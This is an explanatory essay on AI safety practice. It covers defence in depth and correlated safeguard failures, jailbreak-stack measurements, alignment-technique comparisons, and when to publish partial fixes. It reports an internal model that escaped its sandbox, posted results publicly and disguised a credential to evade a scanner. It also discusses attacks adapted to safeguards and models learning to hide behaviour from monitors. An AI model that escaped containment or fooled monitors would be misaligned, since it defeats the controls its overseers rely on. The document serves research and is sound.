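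Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers who proved that a KL penalty can fail, left a job in AI safety because more speculative alignment work seemed to have "no point". Garriga-Alonso thinks models pick up an understanding of human values from human writing, and that AI improves smoothly enough for developers to learn from many failures. Soares disagrees mainly about the smoothness, and expects a sudden change that would leave no time to learn.

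Others thought this optimism was premature. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, said researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said simple methods for overseeing AI had worked better than expected, but that many would start to fail once models were far more capable than people.

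## Can many imperfect protections add up to safety?

If no single method is reliable enough, developers can combine several and hope that each catches what the others miss. Engineers call this defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason pictured it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice is a protection and each hole is a weakness. An accident happens only when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in Reason's model the holes open and close at random, so they rarely line up.

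### Why companies adopted it

Dung and Mai describe a shift among safety researchers from looking for one dependable solution to combining several techniques. Preventing a catastrophe takes extremely reliable protection, and they doubt that any single technique can provide it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles and compares it to practice in aerospace and nuclear power. OpenAI's layers include training models to hold safety values, training them to resist adversarial inputs, monitoring them after release, and information security.

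*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is training that aims to give the model the right goals. In case that fails, the second treats the model as an untrusted insider, so the company monitors what it does and limits what it can access. Shah and colleagues chose these methods partly because they thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready by then.

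They also recommend combining several ways of detecting misuse because these have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", but note that research "has not quantified the benefit". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says more generally that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### The arithmetic

Suppose each of ten layers fails 10% of the time, and harm happens only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, harm happens one time in ten billion. If the layers always fail together, harm happens 10% of the time, the same as with a single layer.

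Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats every layer at once. The shared cause then occurs 1% of the time. For each layer to fail 10% of the time overall, it has to fail by itself in about 9.1% of the remaining cases. The chance that n layers all fail is therefore

0.01 + 0.99 · 0.091ⁿ.

| Layers | Independent | A tenth of failures shared | Always fail together |
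|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

With ten layers, this small overlap makes total failure 100 million times as likely. Adding layers beyond the third hardly reduces the risk, while halving the chance of the shared cause nearly halves it. Developers should therefore focus more on what could defeat all the layers than on how many they have.

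### When something is looking for the holes

Unlike accidents, attackers search for weaknesses. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, so one attack in 1,000 gets through. An attacker who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the attacker can also tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can get past that layer without spoiling the rest of the attack, they need only about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites other researchers who got through a set of safeguards one stage at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layers but expresses doubt that they will be enough by themselves, because defence in depth focuses on preventing accidents.

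A capable model can also search for gaps in its protections. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. This one kept trying for an hour, found a way out and posted its results on a public site. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a scanner and openly explained that it was doing so.

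OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards around defence in depth. Because each of the model's steps could look harmless by itself, the company added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had improved similarly when one classifier began reading whole exchanges. When OpenAI replayed some earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. But OpenAI already knew about these failures, and a model that searches for ways around the safeguards may find others.

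### How much do real safeguards overlap?

Researchers began measuring this in 2026. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Yang compared language models acting as judges with a layer of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text.

| Pair | Missed separately | Missed together if independent | Actually missed together |
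|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would do as well. If P is the share of cases that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, this number is

n = ln P / ln g.

The two Claude models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules plus one model to about 2.1. Even four judges together amount to fewer than two layers, and using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang counted referring an action to a human as a miss, all four judges missed the same 19 of the 560 harmful actions, and adding the rules cut this to 2.

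So a crude layer that works differently can add more than another sophisticated one. But it still has to catch harmful actions, and the rules missed 53% of them on cloud computing and similar tasks, which they did not target. Making a layer more accurate doesn't necessarily help the whole system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no more of the actions that three judges had missed. The study did not test attacks adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

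Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attacks designed against each safeguard. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. One safeguard, a separate model that checks prompts and answers, cut this to 3%. Adding the other six made no clear difference, so the researchers also tested those six without it.

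| How to estimate the success rate against six safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply the success rates against each one | 14% |
| Count the requests that got past every safeguard in separate attacks | 47% |
| Attack all six together | 57% |
| For comparison, attack only the strongest of the six | 65% |

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates made the stack look about four times as good as it was. Much of the overlap in failures arose because some requests were easy to get answered whatever the safeguard. Allowing for this removed 71% of the correlation between the six safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on a second model that refused more readily. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no clear evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond this. Developers still can't multiply the rates, because a request that gets past one safeguard is more likely to get past the others.

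Adding safeguards can also increase wrongful refusals, because any one of them can block a harmless request. The unprotected model refused 8% of harmless requests, and the most restrictive safeguard raised that to 39%. All seven together refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 requests that no safeguard had refused by itself. The models were small and old and the safeguards fairly weak, so the rates are poor evidence about current products. But the results show that testing safeguards separately can make the combination look both safer and more useful than it is.

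Models' errors may overlap more as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by twelve models, where different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Other work it cites found that more capable models make more similar errors, which is a problem for any plan in which strong models check each other.

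### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

It's harder to measure whether different ways of training a safe AI would fail together, because the failures that matter most haven't happened yet. Dung and Mai therefore tried to work it out by argument. They compared RLHF, debate between AI systems, the goal-free Scientist AI and four other techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with an AI that follows written principles.
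- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- Representation engineering finds and edits patterns in a model's activations.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined work.

They then asked whether seven conditions could make each technique fail. This table gives their ratings, where "yes" means the condition is a problem.

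| Technique | High cost | Very high or sudden ability | Early deception | AIs colluding | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to check | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
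| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them would add little protection where those weaknesses arise. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have a different pattern of weaknesses, but both are expensive. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness both clearly have is bad generalisation, where a model behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. However, they knew of no leading model trained with debate.

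These ratings rest heavily on judgement, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same "yes" might still rarely fail together. Some ratings are also debatable. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Nobody has used the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses to train a leading model, so there has been little chance to find more.

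Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other protections that work even if training has failed. They consider these protections promising additions because they differ so much from training methods. Yang's results give this some support, since the rules helped most by working differently from the judges.

### Do the layers have to last?

A combination of partial methods might be enough if it only has to hold until AI systems can help find something better. Cleo Nardo's *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* proposed studying such combinations, and argued against the common belief that alignment will have a single solution. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, defends a version in which the combination keeps early AI systems safe enough to do alignment research.

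Kidd thinks researchers give up on partial methods too easily when they hear a theoretical objection. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is extremely hard in general, but there are fast methods for some restricted versions of the problem. Similarly, a training method that fails in the worst case might work on the first AI systems that can do useful research, and Kidd argues that the only way to find out is to try it.

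The plan also gets some support from Google DeepMind. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities won't make large jumps without large increases in computing power or research effort. If so, developers can test each set of protections on slightly more capable models and don't yet need one that works on arbitrarily capable AI. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their team used to avoid working on the alignment of current models because these seemed poor guides to future risks. They now think progress on current models will probably carry over to the models that will greatly speed up AI research, because the two are similar enough.

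Another argument for combining protections is that the combination should be at least as safe as its best part, which is true if the parts don't interfere with each other. But they can. For example, if developers train a model against a monitor, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from it, which could leave the combination less safe than the monitor alone.

Critics reply that the same few hard problems defeat most partial methods, so the methods fail together in the cases that matter most. They also worry that protections that work today will fail as models become more capable. Suppose five independent layers each fail 10% of the time against today's models, so that all five fail once in 100,000 times. If a more capable model can defeat each layer 80% of the time, all five fail 33% of the time, even if they remain independent. Soares's "sharp left turn" would be an extreme case, because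 the protections would fail just when developers were relying on AI systems to improve them.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems will, for a time, be able to make real progress on alignment but unable to defeat the layers of protection around them. The model that OpenAI paused is evidence for both sides. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and the persistence that made it useful for research also helped it escape its sandbox. But OpenAI had limited and monitored its use, so the company could notice the problem, pause the model and add protections before restoring access. That approach works as long as failures are visible and small enough to recover from. Kidd doesn't want to rely entirely on this strategy either, and supports experiments that look for ways it could fail, as well as work on completely different approaches.

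## When is a known-incomplete fix worth publishing?

Research taste is judgement about which problems and results deserve effort. Researchers use it to choose projects and to decide whether to publish a fix that works only in some cases, spend another year improving it, or drop it and look for the cause of the problem.

### Reasons to publish

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has argued for developing alignment methods even if they have fundamental limits. He doubted that the methods proposed so far would reliably work on superintelligent AI, even if researchers combined them all and solved every practical problem. For example, the best possible interpretability tool could only give people the best explanation they can understand. That might not be enough if a network uses concepts too complicated or alien for people.

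Shlegeris still thought these methods worth developing, partly because they could become parts of better ones. Many plans need some way to see what a network is doing, so interpretability work should help whichever plan succeeds. Researchers also learn to run large machine learning projects together, which they will probably have to do anyway. Much of the effort would be wasted if somebody later found an elegant method that solved all the smaller problems at once, as happened to a lot of older research on vision and language when deep learning arrived.

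Publishing a method also lets other people test it, if they get enough detail. Carlini and colleagues ask for the source code and the trained model, ideally with a single command that runs the whole defence. They explain that the researchers who attacked the 2018 conference defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

Once someone describes a failure, other researchers know to check for it. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that harmless prompts resembling an inoculation prompt could bring misalignment back. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own variant for this before publishing it in September, and found that even prompts that reversed the inoculation's meaning often brought misalignment back.

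An incomplete fix may also help users before anyone has a complete solution. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary computer security combines many imperfect defences, which hamper attackers and give defenders time to respond.

### Reasons to wait

A partial fix can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a patch cuts an agent's failure rate from 10% to 2%. On 1,000 tasks, failures fall from 100 to 20. But if the improvement leads the developer to give the agent 10,000 tasks, there are 200 failures, twice as many as before the patch. Dubiński and colleagues worry about this kind of false confidence in repaired models.

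A partial fix can also draw effort away from fixing the cause of a problem. One reader of Shlegeris's argument feared it could become an excuse to carry on with methods that researchers know won't be enough, instead of making gradual progress towards better ones. Shlegeris shared some of this concern, and complained that researchers often blur the difference between a method that is useful now and one that would still work on much more capable systems.

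A fix may make AI more useful and so speed up its development, which was the main complaint about RLHF.

Researchers and companies may also present ordinary progress as safety progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score based on twelve ordinary tests, such as maths and general knowledge. Then they checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score, counting higher results as safer.

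| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| ANLI | Language questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Brier score | Accuracy and stated confidence together | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to harmful requests | −31.4% |
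| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so MT-Bench and ANLI behave much like capability tests. More capable models do worse on the jailbreak and biosecurity benchmarks, so a company can't improve those results just by training a larger model.

A company that reported only Brier scores could mislead people into thinking that a more accurate model is also better calibrated. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, about five times as high.

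Ren and colleagues say this happens because people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. They think researchers can get this wrong both by patching present flaws and by reasoning from large future risks.

That advice is sensible for deciding where to spend years of work, but it's less convincing as an argument against a quick patch, because users have to use the current model until a better one arrives. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

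### How papers have described their limits

Soares and colleagues set a good example of how to publish a failure. Before presenting their designs for a shutdown button, they listed what a solution would need and wrote that their attempts would "fail in enlightening ways". They used a toy model with three time steps and said it was unrealistic to assume, as the model did, that programmers could define a safe shutdown. They explained where each design failed and which fault looked harder to fix.

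Researchers working on adversarial examples have often claimed much more for their defences. For example, some proposed defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities, as a general way to make any neural network more robust. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes attacks that defeated it. The paper also recommends testing later defences by making altered images that strongly fool an unprotected network and checking that they don't also fool the protected one.

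By 2019 researchers had broken so many defences that Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for testing them.

| Check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | Otherwise nobody can test the claim |
| Attack the whole defence with methods designed for it | It may stop only older attacks |
| Report accuracy when nobody is attacking | The defence may ruin the classifier |
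| Check that larger changes to an image succeed more often | If they don't, the attack is probably faulty |
| Check that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one | The same |
| Release the code and the trained model | Other people can find mistakes |

Carlini and colleagues begin their list by warning readers not to follow it mindlessly. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass them all, even though adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not.

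*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows why that warning was needed. The researchers answer the checklist point by point in an appendix, and they did try several kinds of attack, including one designed for their own model. But under the item on a precise threat model, which should describe the attacker, they describe their defence instead, saying that it has no attack detector or denoiser and does not hide its gradients.

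Eykholt and colleagues think the scepticism has gone too far. Researchers have broken so many defences, they write, that a new one has to be "almost perfect" to get published. Reviewers often suspect that a defence's authors tested it badly, even without evidence of a flaw. Authors rarely have time to run enough new tests before the decision, so they have little reason to improve a partial defence.

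Papers about attacks are easier to publish, according to Eykholt and colleagues. They cite an attack on software that detects hospital staff looking at patient records they shouldn't see. The attack assumes that a nurse or doctor has full access to the detection software. Even the weaker version assumes that the attacker knows 30% of a week's record requests, or about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about 140. An attacker with enough help from the IT department to get the rest could simply bypass the software.

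The complaint about reviewers is hard to check because few people see rejected papers. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had appeared at leading conferences, so reviewers were still accepting defences that were far from perfect at that time. A fairer rule would be to demand accurate claims rather than strong defences. Reviewers shouldn't reject a defence for stopping only half of all attacks if its authors say so.

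Eykholt and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask researchers to judge the whole system. Many attacks need a large number of strange requests, and a company can watch for these even if its model is vulnerable. UK AISI later recommended similar monitoring against automated searches for jailbreaks.

### What to state about a partial fix

These cases suggest a procedure for publishing a known-incomplete fix. It is inferred from what helped and what went wrong in them, and has no experimental support of its own.

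1. Name the cause that the fix leaves in place, so that other people know where the failure may come back.
2. State the scope, including the kind of system, the training method and the attacks or conditions the fix should withstand.
3. Invite tests aimed at the fix. Release the code and suggest the test most likely to defeat it.
4. Report the costs, such as lost accuracy or wrongful refusals.
5. List the known failures, even those without an explanation.
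6. Say what result would retire the fix.

It is best to settle the last item before anyone else tests the fix, because it's tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards.

### Inoculation prompting

Two teams published inoculation prompting in October 2025, and both acknowledged its limits. Tan and colleagues reported that prompts could bring the suppressed behaviour back fairly easily and that a little of it still appeared in ordinary answers. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning to write in capitals, a behaviour they wanted to keep.

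In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) warned that the method requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. Longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and some inoculated models became more willing to follow harmful requests. Both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

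About four months later, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) questioned part of the explanation. If every training example starts with the same sentence, a model may learn to show the trained behavior only after that sentence, regardless of what the sentence says. Leaving the sentence out then suppresses everything the model learned from those examples, good and bad.

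To test this, Riché and Warncke revisited seven of the earlier set-ups and tried irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. Some irrelevant prompts suppressed the unwanted behaviour too, although in the Spanish and capitals experiment they strengthened both habits. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways brought back much of the wanted behaviour, but usually also some of the unwanted behaviour.

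They concluded that this accounts for part of the effect in at least some cases, but couldn't say how much. They used weaker models and only one training run per result. The content of the prompt probably does matter, since Tan and colleagues had found that a similar-looking placebo didn't work.

Riché and Warncke had both worked on Tan and colleagues' paper, and Tan helped write Dubiński and colleagues' April paper. So people close to the original work found much of what was wrong with it within about six months. Papers led by other researchers, including Dymkiewicz and Kwon, followed later in 2026.

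*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a different kind of limit. A model that stops agreeing with a user's false claim must also give the right answer, which inoculation rarely achieved on problems about greatest common divisors.

The two original papers cover most of the six items well. Tan and colleagues even suggested that a model might learn to show the behaviour only after a trigger, which is the cause that inoculation leaves in place. But neither team's list of limitations names a result that should make developers give up on the method. Either of two results would qualify: that an irrelevant prompt works equally well in most realistic set-ups, or that inoculated models misbehave more in ordinary use than models trained without inoculation. Neither has turned up so far, and publishing early seems to have been the right decision because it led to better versions and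 a clearer idea of the risks.

### A defence that hid the gradient

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues published k-Winners-Take-All, a defence for image classifiers. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. Suppose k is 2 and the outputs are 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10. The layer keeps the 0.90 and the 0.80. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.81, the layer keeps that one instead of the second. The network's answer can therefore jump after a very small change to the image, and an attacker can no longer use the gradient to work out how to alter the image.

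The jumps were intentional, but they don't remove the altered images that fool the network. An attacker can look for these without a gradient, for example by trying many small changes and averaging the results. Athalye and colleagues had explained why hiding the gradient isn't enough two years before this defence came out. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed it the year it was published.

The first step of the procedure would have exposed the problem. A paper that named the remaining cause would have said that the vulnerable images still exist and that the method only makes them harder to find with a gradient. The obvious test would then have been an attack that doesn't use gradients. If that attack had succeeded with changes of the permitted size, researchers would have abandoned the defence.

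It would also have been necessary to check the method's drawbacks and whether it helps when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. With all this stated, k-Winners-Take-All might have been an interesting experiment on gradients, but it would have been hard to present as a defence.

The field handled outside testing well. The code for all thirteen defences was public or available on request. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before publishing. One team didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

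### Publishing, deploying and relying on a fix

Researchers can reasonably publish a fix if their claims are accurate, others can learn from it, and publication won't do more harm than good. Even a method that fails completely can meet this standard.

Before deploying a fix, a developer needs evidence that the fix will improve its product even after accounting for the drawbacks. The developer should also compare the fix with simpler options, such as a clearer prompt.

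Relying on a fix means doing something that would be too dangerous without it, such as removing another safeguard or releasing a more capable model. This requires evidence about the worst case, which ordinary testing provides very little of. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may succeed.

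A developer can deploy a fix without relying on it. Anthropic, for example, runs monitors based on interpretability research but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Soares and colleagues held publishing to a much lower standard than building. They published shutdown designs they knew had failed, but wrote in the same paper that being unable to make a highly autonomous agent corrigible seemed reason enough to give up on a project.
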